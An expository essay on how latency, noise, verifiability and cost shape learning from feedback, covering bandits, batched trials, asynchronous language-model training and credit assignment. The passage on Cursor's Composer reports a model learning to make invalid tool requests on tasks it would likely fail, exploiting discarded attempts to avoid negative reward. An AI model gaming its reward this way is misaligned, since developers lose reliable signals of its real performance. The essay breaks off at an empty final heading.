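# Latency, noise, verifiability and cost as separate dimensions of learning feedback

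## Fast and slow domains, and what the contrast leaves out

Feedback is any information about how good an action was that reaches a learner after the action. How quickly people and machines learn depends a good deal on the kind of feedback they get. At least four properties of feedback can vary separately: how long a result takes to arrive, how much it varies by chance, whether an agreed test can settle success, and what each result costs. Writers on AI progress often divide domains into fast ones, such as board games and computer code, and slow ones, such as medicine and economic policy. This division has some merit, but it treats the four properties as one.

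### The learning loop

A learner acts, receives a result, changes how it acts, and repeats the process. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies this loop, has precise terms for its parts. The example of a home baker trying to make a better loaf is enough to introduce them.

The baker's recipe is a *policy*, the rule by which a learner chooses actions. (For a trained AI model, the policy is the way the model behaves.) Baking one loaf is an *episode*, a complete attempt from start to result. The baker makes five decisions in each episode: how much water to add, how long to knead, how long to let the dough rise, how hot to set the oven and when to take the loaf out. The *horizon* of the episode, written H, is therefore 5. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph, defines H as the number of time steps in each episode. Each step here is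 a decision and has no fixed duration, so H is 5 whether the dough rises for an hour or overnight.

The family scores the loaf out of ten. That score is the *reward*, the number the learner tries to raise. The goal, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is to choose the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards. For an episode of H steps this comes to

V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

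where r₁ is the reward after the first decision and E is the average over everything chance might do. For the baker every term except the last is zero, since nobody scores the kneading.

The baker never observes V itself, only single loaves. Each loaf gives one *sample*, the result of one trial. If the baker makes six loaves from the same recipe on Saturday and tastes them all before adjusting the recipe, they produce six samples in one *learning round*, a single cycle of acting, receiving results and changing the policy. Many loose claims about "fast" learning come from ignoring the difference between samples and rounds.

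The baking example illustrates all four properties. *Latency*, written L, is the clock time between acting and receiving the result, here a few hours. *Noise* is random variation in the result when the baker repeats the same recipe. *Verifiability* is the degree to which success can be established by an agreed test that people can apply reliably. The baker can measure how high the loaf rose with a ruler, but has no comparable test for how good it tastes. *Cost* is the money, labor, computation or harm involved in obtaining one result, here flour, gas and part of an afternoon.

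### AlphaZero and the self-driving car

The best-known version of the claim that the real world limits the speed of AI comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Both improve through similar feedback loops. Better driving technology lets cars drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the technology. Yet AlphaZero needed hours, while self-driving has taken more than two decades. They attribute the difference to safety. Errors on the road are dangerous, so developers could expand each round of driving only somewhat beyond the last.

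Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument from cars to other uses of AI. The stakes are far lower for an AI agent that books travel or answers customers, but its mistakes are still serious enough to make learning on the job awkward. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so the feedback loop may have to run separately in each sector or even each firm, and privacy concerns keep firms from pooling what they learn. Discovering new knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor see the "social costs of experimentation" as a hard limit that societies probably will not and should not lift for the sake of AI development.

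The contrast seems mostly right, but it leaves out which property of feedback makes learning easy or hard in each example. Driving has short latency, since a near miss is over in seconds, and a collision is a fairly clear sign of failure. The difficulties are the cost in injuries and deaths and the rarity of the most instructive events. Economic policy has long latency, with effects that take years to appear, but its feedback is also noisy, because economies fluctuate for unrelated reasons, and hard to verify, because economists dispute what would count as success. Making crashes harmless would make driving much easier to learn, but no similar change would shorten the wait for the effects of a tax reform.

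AlphaZero's speed also has several sources. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that chess training took 9 hours, 44 million games and 700,000 neural-network updates. AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish, the 2016 computer-chess champion, after 4 hours. If each update counts as a learning round, it completed about 22 rounds a second, with about 63 new games per round.

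Much of that speed came from playing thousands of games at once. The program spent 40 milliseconds on each move, and 5,000 specialized chips generated the games in parallel. If each chip played one game at a time, the latency was the length of a game, just under 4 seconds. One chip working alone would have needed about five years to play the same 44 million games. The program could finish in nine hours because latency was short, each game cost little enough to play millions of them, losing did no harm, and the rules score the final position unambiguously.

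### Pulling the dimensions apart

Writing has fast feedback and poor verifiability. A language model drafts an essay in seconds and a reader can rate it in minutes, but another reader may rate it differently. Legal filings are also hard to verify. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, whereas a filing has no single correct version and reasonable people disagree about strategy. Faster ratings would not resolve that disagreement.

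Clinical trials have the opposite profile. Researchers can agree on whether a patient was alive after five years, but they have to wait five years to find out. Suppose each trial follows 2,000 patients and the researchers wait for its results before designing the next. In thirty years they get 12,000 samples but only six learning rounds. Doubling the number of patients in each trial would double the samples without adding any rounds.

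Large experiments can give quick, checkable results and still be slow to learn from because of their cost. When engineers test-fire a new rocket engine, they know within minutes whether it held its thrust for the planned burn, and nobody disputes the reading. But they cannot run the test a thousand times a day, because each one uses up fuel, staff time and sometimes the engine.

The remaining dimension is noise, which the stock market isolates well. A share's price is available within the day, free to look up and beyond dispute, so stock picking has excellent feedback on latency, cost and verifiability. It is still notoriously hard to learn from that feedback, because almost all of the movement in a single share's price has nothing to do with the skill of the person who bet on it.

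### Verifier's law and the conditions for practice

AI researchers have their own lists of what makes a task learnable, and two short essays have been especially influential. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei observes that many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. He proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and breaks verifiability into five conditions. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" something and gives three conditions for the environment.

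| Source | Condition | Dimensions involved | What it merges or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are | Verifiability | Leaves out whether anyone can apply the agreed standard reliably |
| Wei | Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Latency, cost | Merges waiting for events with the labor of checking |
| Wei | Scalable to verify: many solutions at once | Cost | Adds samples to a round without adding rounds |
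| Wei | Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | Noise, verifiability | Merges random error with systematic error |
| Wei | Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | None of the four directly | Concerns how much a single result can teach |
| Karpathy | Resettable: a new attempt can start | Cost | Leaves out the price of the failed attempt |
| Karpathy | Efficient: many attempts are possible | Latency, cost | Merges a short wait with a low price |
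| Karpathy | Rewardable: an automated process scores attempts | Verifiability, cost | Merges an agreed test with an automatic one |

The condition "fast to verify" shows why merging the dimensions matters. Wei gives two examples of tasks that take longer to verify than to propose. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that diet is good for people in general. The two tasks fail the condition for unrelated reasons. More fact-checkers would finish checking the essay sooner, but more nutritionists would not shorten the wait for the diet's effects to appear.

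These lists cover noise least well. Karpathy does not mention it, and Wei considers only noise in the check, so a task with a very random outcome would pass if that outcome could be checked accurately. For example, a casino can verify every spin of a roulette wheel in seconds, but a gambler can watch spins for years without learning to predict them. Both lists also contain little about harm. This hardly matters for the problems Wei has in mind. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses elaborate guess-and-check on problems such as fitting 11 unit hexagons into the smallest possible outer hexagon, where a bad guess does no harm.

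Wei rightly points out that people can make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition math problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does much the same for code. Someone has to produce the key or the tests only once, and every later check takes little effort. His evidence for the law itself is weaker. He observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far and that most were easy to verify, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so other evidence is needed to establish whether verifiability predicts where AI improves.

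### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists had asked much the same question about people well before this. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) calls a learning environment *kind* if it gives people timely and accurate feedback on their judgments, and *wicked* if feedback is missing or misleading. Acting can itself make an environment wicked, since taking one option can prevent a person from ever learning how the others would have turned out.

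In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman, a student of bias, and Klein, an admirer of expert skill, agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between the cues a person can pick up and what happens next. The person must also have had adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses who sense that an infant is developing an infection meet both conditions. People who predict the price of individual stocks or distant political events do not, because the cues barely exist.

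The phrase "rapid and unequivocal" combines latency with verifiability, but Kahneman and Klein do account for noise. They count poker as a high-validity environment because good play improves the odds, even though it doesn't win every hand, and players can learn it. They also found that skill varies more by task than by profession. Auditors can be expert on accounts receivable and much weaker at spotting fraud. Labels like "medicine" and "law" are therefore questionable units of analysis, since the feedback on two tasks in the same office can differ in every dimension.

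Kahneman and Klein's conditions are about human intuition, and machines need not share all of its limits. They cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency, because a formula can use weak cues the same way every time. Enough samples can also make up for a lot of noise in the feedback.

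In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) compare the setting where someone learns with the setting where that person applies the lesson. They call the environment kind if the two settings differ only through random error, even when predictions are poor, and wicked if they differ systematically. Larger samples might not correct a systematic difference. For example, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed, even after another ten years of hiring.

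Their most striking case is a New York physician of the early twentieth century, known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues, predicted typhoid and was always right, because his unwashed hands were giving them the disease. His feedback confirmed a false theory every time, even though it looked excellent on all four dimensions: it came fairly soon, it hardly varied, the illness was unmistakable, and it cost him nothing.

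A small calculation shows how extra data can even make things worse. Suppose recipe A is truly better than recipe B by 0.3 points, scores for the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the taster unknowingly adds half a point for B's darker crust. On average B now scores 0.2 points higher. With n loaves of each recipe, the random error in the difference has a standard deviation of √(2/n), which is 0.45 for ten loaves and 0.045 for a thousand. After ten loaves of each, the baker picks the wrong recipe about 67% of the time. After a thousand, the baker picks it practically always. An unbiased taster would have pointed to A 75% of the time after ten loaves, and practically always after a thousand. (A taster who added half a point to every loaf would do no damage, since the error cancels in the comparison.)

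A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, failed in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor recount how the software company Epic built a model that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, information that would not exist when a prediction could still be useful. More records of the same kind would have repeated the mistake. The developers needed records limited to what was known when the prediction had to be made.

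## Latency: what waiting for results costs

Running more trials at once does not shorten the wait for results. A result that takes time L to arrive can influence only actions taken at least L after the one that produced it. If each trial builds on the result of the last, a period of length C therefore has room for at most C/L trials. Thirty years of five-year clinical trials, for example, allow only six rounds of learning, however many patients take part at once.

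A learner often has to keep making choices while it waits for results. A website that shows someone an advertisement has to choose advertisements for many other visitors before it can record whether the first one clicked. Each of those choices uses somewhat outdated information, and the loss from the delay is the reward missed by choosing without the pending results.

### Delay in a multi-armed bandit

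The simplest setting in which to calculate that cost is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. A learner chooses again and again among K options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Each episode contains one decision, so H is 1. The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the reward lost by learning on the job, compared with always using the best fixed policy. If the best option has average reward μ* and the option chosen on trial t has average reward μ(t), the regret after T trials is

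R(T) = Tμ* − E[μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

With few options and immediate results, a good algorithm keeps regret over T trials to roughly √T, even in the worst case. For 10,000 trials, that is about 100 points, or 0.01 points per trial.

Delay can raise regret a little or a lot. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) showed in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay adds to regret when results come from a fixed random process, and multiplies it when the environment may change adversarially, meaning in any way, including the worst for the learner. Both effects depend on the number of outstanding results, which are those the learner is still waiting for. At one trial a minute and a delay of 99 minutes, 99 results are outstanding at any moment.

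In a fixed process, a news site might be choosing between two headlines whose click rates never change. A click on headline A is equally informative whether the visitor came just now or 99 minutes ago. Joulani and colleagues use this to adapt an algorithm designed for instant results, by keeping a queue of stored results for each option. When the algorithm selects A, it receives a stored result for A at once. If the queue is empty, the site keeps showing A until a result for A arrives. The algorithm therefore always receives the result of one choice before making the next. Delay adds loss only through extra showings of the worse headline during the wait, and there can be no more of these than there are outstanding results. If headline B earns 0.1 fewer clicks per visitor and at most 99 results are outstanding, the site loses at most 9.9 clicks to delay, however long it runs.

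In an adversarial environment an old result may be useless. If rewards stay constant for 100 trials and then change just as results from the old rewards start to arrive, the 10,000 trials contain only 100 distinct situations, and the learner repeats each mistake 100 times. For this case Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the learner. Each copy makes a choice and waits for its result before choosing again, and if every copy is waiting, the program starts a new one. With 99 outstanding results it needs 100 copies, each of which handles 100 trials as if there were no delay. Each copy has a regret of about √100 = 10, so the total is about 1,000, ten times the regret without delay.

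Running copies is wasteful because no copy learns from the others' results. Joulani and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove the multiplied regret was unavoidable for bandits, and that estimate turned out to be somewhat too pessimistic. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) cites a 2016 result by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues that the best achievable regret with K options, T trials and a fixed delay of D trials is about √((K + D)T). Over 10,000 trials, a delay of 99 raises this from 141 to 1,005 with two options, and from 1,000 to 1,411 with 100 options. The delay multiplies regret by seven with two options but by only 1.4 with 100, because a learner with 100 options to explore would be slow even without the delay.

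Real domains fall between the two models. Human biology is close to the fixed process. A drug that lowered blood pressure five years ago still lowers it, so a late result is nearly as useful as an early one. Payment fraud is closer to the adversarial case. A bank that learns of a fraud after 60 days may be learning about a scheme the criminals have already dropped.

### A few large rounds

Clinical trials are an extreme case of delay, because researchers treat whole groups of patients before they see any results. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016) asked in *Batched Bandit Problems* how well a learner can do if it must treat T patients in M rounds. Their policy for two treatments gives each one to half the patients in a round and then checks whether either is clearly better. If so, everyone gets that treatment from then on. If neither is clearly better before the last round, everyone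 in that round gets the treatment with the higher average so far, because anything learned in the last round comes too late to use.

The regret of this policy is at most about

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the bound to K options, which multiplies it by √K. They also proved that no policy limited to M rounds can do substantially better, even if it sets the size of each round after seeing earlier results. For a million trials the bound gives:

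| Rounds (M) | Exponent of T | Approximate regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,683 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,585 |
| No limit | 1/2 | 1,000 |

No learning happens with a single round. The second round removes 99% of the potential loss, and by the fourth the learner is within 60% of what it could achieve by updating after every trial.

The exponents come from balancing the losses in successive rounds. Before any results arrive, a bad choice may lose about a point per trial, so a first round of n trials can lose about n points. Those trials are enough to detect any difference larger than about 1/√n. Missing a smaller one loses at most about 1/√n per trial for the rest of the program, or about T/√n in a program of T trials. With two rounds, the worst-case loss is smallest when these two losses are equal, so n = T/√n, which gives n = T^(2/3), or 10,000 trials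 out of a million. With three rounds, the schedule used by Gao and colleagues puts the first decision after about 2,700 trials and the second after about 139,000. The rounds have to grow because three equal rounds would commit a third of a million trials before the first result.

The number of rounds needed to come close to the rate possible with unlimited rounds is of the order of log log T, where T is the number of trials. With logarithms to base 2, this is about 4.3 for a million trials and 5.3 for a trillion. Four rounds of five years each still take twenty years, but researchers in this setting would gain little from being able to change course after every patient.

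This result is for the worst case. When one option is much better than the rest, an unlimited learner can get far below √T, and matching it takes on the order of log T rounds, about 14 for a million trials. The result also assumes a stable environment. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) shows that in the adversarial case, a learner with K options needs at least on the order of √(T/K) rounds to match the unlimited rate, or about 700 for a million trials and two options.

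Batches also help when some results arrive much later than others. *A Reduction-based Framework for Sequential Decision Making with Delayed Feedback* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) converts algorithms that work in batches into ones that tolerate random delays. One version of its regret bounds depends on how long a fraction q of results takes to arrive, but the main part of the regret grows by a factor of 1/q. If half the results arrive within a week and the rest take years, the bound depends on the one-week delay, and its main part doubles. This works only if a result's delay is unrelated to whether it is a success. Cancer patients who relapse late look like successes at first, so a study that closes early will make the treatment look better than it is.

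### When one decision opens the way to the next

A bandit learner can try every option in its first round. But in a problem with many decisions per episode, some situations arise only after good earlier decisions, so the learner gets no data about them until it finds those decisions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study latency by counting deployments. In each deployment the learner runs a policy, collects a large batch of episodes and only then chooses a new policy, so each deployment is one learning round. They prove that in the worst case the number of deployments must grow nearly in proportion to the horizon H. Larger batches reduce this number only logarithmically.

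For example, suppose a maze has 60 rooms in a row, each with ten doors, only one of which leads on. A wrong door ends the attempt. In the first deployment, the learner makes a million attempts, choosing doors at random, and on average one of them gets through six rooms. The next deployment can follow that route and explore the next six rooms, so the whole maze takes about ten deployments. With a billion attempts per deployment, the learner advances nine rooms at a time and needs seven deployments, so making a thousand times as many attempts per deployment saves three deployments.

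Huang and colleagues describe this as pushing an "information boundary" forward a few steps per deployment. Solving the maze in one deployment would take about 10^60 random attempts. The theorem rules out such brute force by requiring the batch size to grow no faster than a fixed power of the horizon and the other measures of the problem's size.

Their medical example is a treatment divided into stages. If the treatment in one stage does not work, the patient may refuse to continue, and doctors then have too few patients from whom to learn what works in the next stage. Enrolling ten times as many people helps only a little, since most of them leave at the same point. Once doctors have found a good treatment for that stage, they can begin to learn about the following one. (Working out which stage deserves the credit for a recovery is a separate difficulty.)

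The number of deployments needed also depends on whether people in the same deployment can receive different policies. When every patient must follow a single fixed rule, that number grows with the horizon multiplied by the number of features that describe the problem. Randomizing within a deployment removes most of the dependence on the number of features.

These are worst cases, and some real problems allow shortcuts. Huang and colleagues point out that fewer deployments may be enough if episodes can start from a wide range of situations. For example, doctors studying the fourth stage of a treatment might recruit patients who have already completed three stages elsewhere. Otherwise, the horizon determines how many rounds the learner needs, and latency determines how long each round takes. A staged treatment that needs only five rounds may therefore take a decade, while a hard computer game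 that needs hundreds may finish within a day.

### Retraining on live users

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model on customers' responses. The model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or ignores it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

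Programmers respond to a suggestion almost immediately, but a learning round takes much longer. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its suggestion model and collect the data for the next update, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, so a two-hour round could draw on about 33 million of them. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

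In March 2026 Cursor reported using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users usually give feedback within an hour and that a full cycle takes about five hours. Most of that time goes to turning billions of tokens of user activity into rewards, updating the model, testing it for regressions and releasing it, which is not latency in the narrow sense. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, but the company can repeat the cycle more than a thousand times a year.

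Composer also showed that missing results can teach a model the wrong behavior. Cursor originally discarded attempts in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. Those attempts never received a negative reward, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid requests as failures.

The team expects feedback to arrive more slowly but become clearer as the model takes on longer tasks, because users will be judging finished work. Longer latency would then come with better verifiability.

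### Outdated attempts in language-model training

Cursor releases each version quickly because its method uses the rewards of recent actions to estimate how to change the policy, and the estimate is reliable only if the current policy produced those actions. After an update, the old data is no longer reliable for this purpose. In the headline problem, by contrast, a result about headline A stays useful. A language model has far too many possible responses to keep an average reward for each one, so it improves by small steps, and the best next step depends on the current policy.

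The same problem arises inside AI laboratories, even without users. In ordinary, synchronous training, a model attempts a batch of problems and the trainer waits for the slowest attempt to finish before updating the model. In asynchronous training, the model keeps generating attempts while the trainer works. This avoids idle machines, but some of the attempts the trainer uses come from a version of the model that is several updates old.

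Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured both sides of this trade. An update took 97 seconds on average in synchronous training and 26 seconds in asynchronous training. But within 300 updates, synchronous training reached 41.1% average accuracy on six sets of competition mathematics problems, and asynchronous training only 36.3%. When the model could also run code over several turns, the figures were 45.1% and 29.2%. (That test used a different model, so longer tasks may not explain the whole of the larger gap.)

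Much of the damage was avoidable, because finished attempts were piling up in a queue faster than the trainer could use them. Li and colleagues filtered out the surplus, starting with attempts that had waited a long time or that the current model had become unlikely to produce. Accuracy rose to 41.3% and 47.9%, and an update took 28 seconds. A version of the filter that ignored time in the queue brought no improvement on the mathematics problems without code.

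The staleness a training run can tolerate depends on the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both for a common training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Every S updates, they refreshed the policy that generated the attempts, and they used a constant learning rate η. In their main tests on two small Llama models, every run with S × η up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ remained stable, and reward dropped suddenly and severely in every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or above. Doubling the interval between refreshes therefore meant halving the learning rate to keep S × η the same.

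The product S × η is roughly how far the policy can move before fresh data arrives. If a trainer makes more updates between refreshes, each update has to be smaller, so the policy still can't safely move any further in that time. Some of the runs that became unstable improved at first, so early progress was a poor predictor of stability.

Song and colleagues deliberately left out corrections for old data, but a good correction can keep accuracy nearly constant as the data gets older. The method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) held a small model's accuracy between 46.3% and 46.6% as the interval between refreshes rose from 8 to 128 updates. Other corrections are less complete. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), raising the number of updates per batch of attempts from 4 to 16 lowered average accuracy for every algorithm tested,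 with or without the paper's proposed correction.

Old attempts can also look worse than they are. *DORA* (2026) reports that 58.9% of fresh attempts were correct, compared with 55.6% of attempts that were one update old. But harder problems need longer answers, which are more likely to finish after an update. Among problems of equal difficulty, the gap disappeared. This suggests that a delay of one update does very little harm, although the comparison covers only the attempts, not the models trained on them. Discarding attempts purely by age is also risky, because it would disproportionately remove hard problems.

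Some staleness can be worth accepting for speed. In the main experiment of *RLAX* (2025), a looser limit on the age of attempts cut the time per step from 75 to 45 seconds and made reward rise faster in wall-clock time. With a smaller model and very few samples, high staleness slowed learning.

Reusing old attempts also saves the compute needed to generate new ones. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) compares small and large batches when training on one fixed collection of attempts. Small batches allowed 1,259 updates and reached 44.2% accuracy. Large batches allowed fewer updates, so the data became less outdated, but accuracy reached only 41.9%. When the total was fixed at 4,096 updates, the best results came from collecting new attempts every 1,024 updates, for four collections in all.

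## Credit assignment: which action earned a late reward

A reward can come late because of a long wait or because of a long chain of decisions. A five-year drug trial with one decision per patient, whether to give the drug, has a horizon of 1, so there is no other decision to credit for the result. A video game may finish in minutes, but the player has to work out which of a thousand moves won it.

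*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines credit assignment as the problem of determining which actions are responsible for the rewards a learner observes. The learner has complete records of its attempts and has to interpret them, unlike in the 60-room maze, where it had no data about the later rooms.

### How a reward travels back

The home baker makes five decisions per loaf, and the family scores only the finished loaf. Suppose the baker uses the same recipe every time and always gets 8 points. Before each decision, a learning program without this information estimates how many points are still to come. These five estimates, or *values*, all start at 0 and should end at 8.

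*Monte Carlo* learning waits until the episode ends, then moves every estimate toward the *return*, the total reward that followed. If each update closes half the gap, all five estimates rise to 4 after the first loaf, 6 after the second and 7 after the third.

*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning updates after each decision, without waiting for the end:

vₜ ← vₜ + α(rₜ + vₜ₊₁ − vₜ).

Here vₜ is the value before decision t, rₜ is the reward right after it, and α is the share of the gap that an update closes. After the first loaf only the last estimate changes, because each earlier one moves toward a neighbor that is still 0. With α = 1/2, the score travels back one decision per loaf:

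| After loaf | Water | Kneading | Rising | Oven heat | Taking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.75 |

With TD, the estimate for the water takes 14 loaves to come within 10% of the right value, compared with four with Monte Carlo. These counts depend heavily on α. If each estimate is the plain average of all the values it has moved toward so far, TD needs about 1,000 loaves and Monte Carlo needs one. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD needs to correct such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps between an action and its reward.

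TD is still useful because real results are noisy. If the baker gets the water right and then burns the loaf, Monte Carlo lowers the estimate for the water too. TD updates that estimate using the estimated value of the dough, which may already be accurate after a hundred earlier loaves, so one burnt loaf barely changes it. TD estimates therefore vary less than Monte Carlo estimates, which have high variance, but they are biased until the later values are right. Intermediate methods use the results of several steps before relying on an estimate, and one family of them, TD(λ), combines estimates made over different numbers of steps. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, most language-model training uses Monte Carlo because the reward usually arrives only at the end.

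*Discounting* reduces the weight of later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return after decision t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a final score of 8 counts as 8 for taking the loaf out but only 5.2 for the water. Discounting keeps a lot of unrelated noise out of early estimates, but it undervalues early decisions with late effects. In a thousand-move game with γ = 0.99, the first move gets about 0.004% of the final reward. The factor usually applies per decision, not per unit of time, so a trial with one decision and a five-year wait involves no discounting.

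### The policy gradient and its noise

A program can also improve its policy directly, by making actions more likely if they led to good results. The *policy gradient* gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. Without discounting it is

∇V(π) = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (Gₜ − b(sₜ))],

where the sum runs over the H decisions, sₜ is the situation before decision t, and aₜ is the action the policy chose. The term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) points toward making that action more likely. The return Gₜ, minus a *baseline* b(sₜ), determines how far to go and whether to go forward or back.

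Suppose half of a baker's loaves score 7 and half score 9. Without a baseline, every score makes the recipe behind it more likely, and the policy improves only because the higher scores have a slightly larger effect. Subtracting a baseline of 8 changes the multipliers to −1 and +1, and their average square falls from 65 to 1. The average update stays the same because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so updates with the same multiplier for every action cancel out when weighted by how often the policy chooses each one.

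A baseline cannot remove the noise that comes from the other decisions in an episode. Suppose an episode has H decisions, and at each one the policy chooses at random between an option that adds a point and one that subtracts a point. Changing one decision changes the total by two points, but the other H − 1 decisions make the total vary with a standard deviation of √(H − 1). With 5 decisions, the two-point difference reaches twice its standard error after about 16 episodes. With 1,000 decisions, it takes about 4,000 episodes. If the learner saw the points for each decision separately, trying each option once would show which was better.

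Noise in the score usually grows with the horizon, but not always. A long episode adds little noise if most of its decisions hardly matter, or if the same early choice nearly always leads to the same ending.

### One score for every token

A language model writes its answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is a decision, so an answer of 1,000 tokens has a horizon of 1,000 decisions, even though a program may check the final result in a fraction of a second.

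An older training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second model to estimate the value after each token. This model is often about as large as the one in training, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program gives answer i the score

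Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group).

Every token in the answer receives that same score. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each token in the correct answer receives +1.5 and each token in the others receives −0.5. If the correct answer contains a mistake that the model later noticed and fixed, the update also makes that mistake more likely.

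When every token in an answer gets the same score, training reinforces a habit in right answers and discourages it in wrong ones. If the habit is equally common in both, these updates cancel out over many answers. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) derives a more general result. With large groups, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as one that credits each token with the change it makes to the chance of success. Using one score per answer therefore mostly adds noise, which a trainer can reduce with more samples.

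Another method, VinePPO, measures the value partway through an answer by having the model finish it several times from that point. This gives a more accurate estimate, but *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) notes that the extra continuations can require a lot of compute as responses get longer.

### Moving the reward to the action that earned it

Return redistribution keeps the total reward the same but changes when the learner receives it. In the RUDDER method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, a neural network reads an episode and predicts its final return at every step. Each action's reward is the change in the prediction at that step. For the baker, the predicted score might start at 6, stay there after the water, rise to 7 after kneading and to 9 after a good rise, then drop to 6 when the baker sets the oven too hot. The loaf is average, but the decision behind the good rise earns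 2 points and the oven setting loses 3.

If the prediction is perfect, the expected future reward after any action is zero, so learning an action's value only requires averaging the rewards that immediately follow it. An imperfect prediction slows learning, but the best policy stays the same as long as the redistributed rewards add up to the original total.

On small artificial tasks, RUDDER's advantage over TD grew exponentially with the delay. The benefit was much smaller on 52 Atari games, where RUDDER scored higher than its PPO baseline on 29 and lower on 23, though it improved scores considerably on four games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the prediction network takes time to train and can create spurious rewards.

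*Process supervision* adds new information by judging each step, whereas *outcome supervision* judges only the final result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to math problems. They trained two models to recognize good solutions, one on these labels and the other on final answers. When each model picked from 100 attempts at recent science and math exam questions, the step-trained model was right 72.9% of the time and the outcome-trained model 63.8%. Process supervision also did better in a smaller comparison on identical solutions. Both experiments tested how well a model selects answers, without using its judgments to train the model that writes them. Lightman and colleagues also cite earlier work on grade-school math in which the two kinds of supervision gave similar final performance.

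Dividing credit more finely does not help by itself. *ProCredit* (2026) compares rewarding an AI agent's progress once per turn (one message or action) with spreading the same reward across the turn's tokens. The task completion rate was higher with per-turn rewards, by 8.3 percentage points for a small model and 3.6 for a larger one. Spreading the reward across tokens diluted it without adding information.

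### Step rewards in video editing

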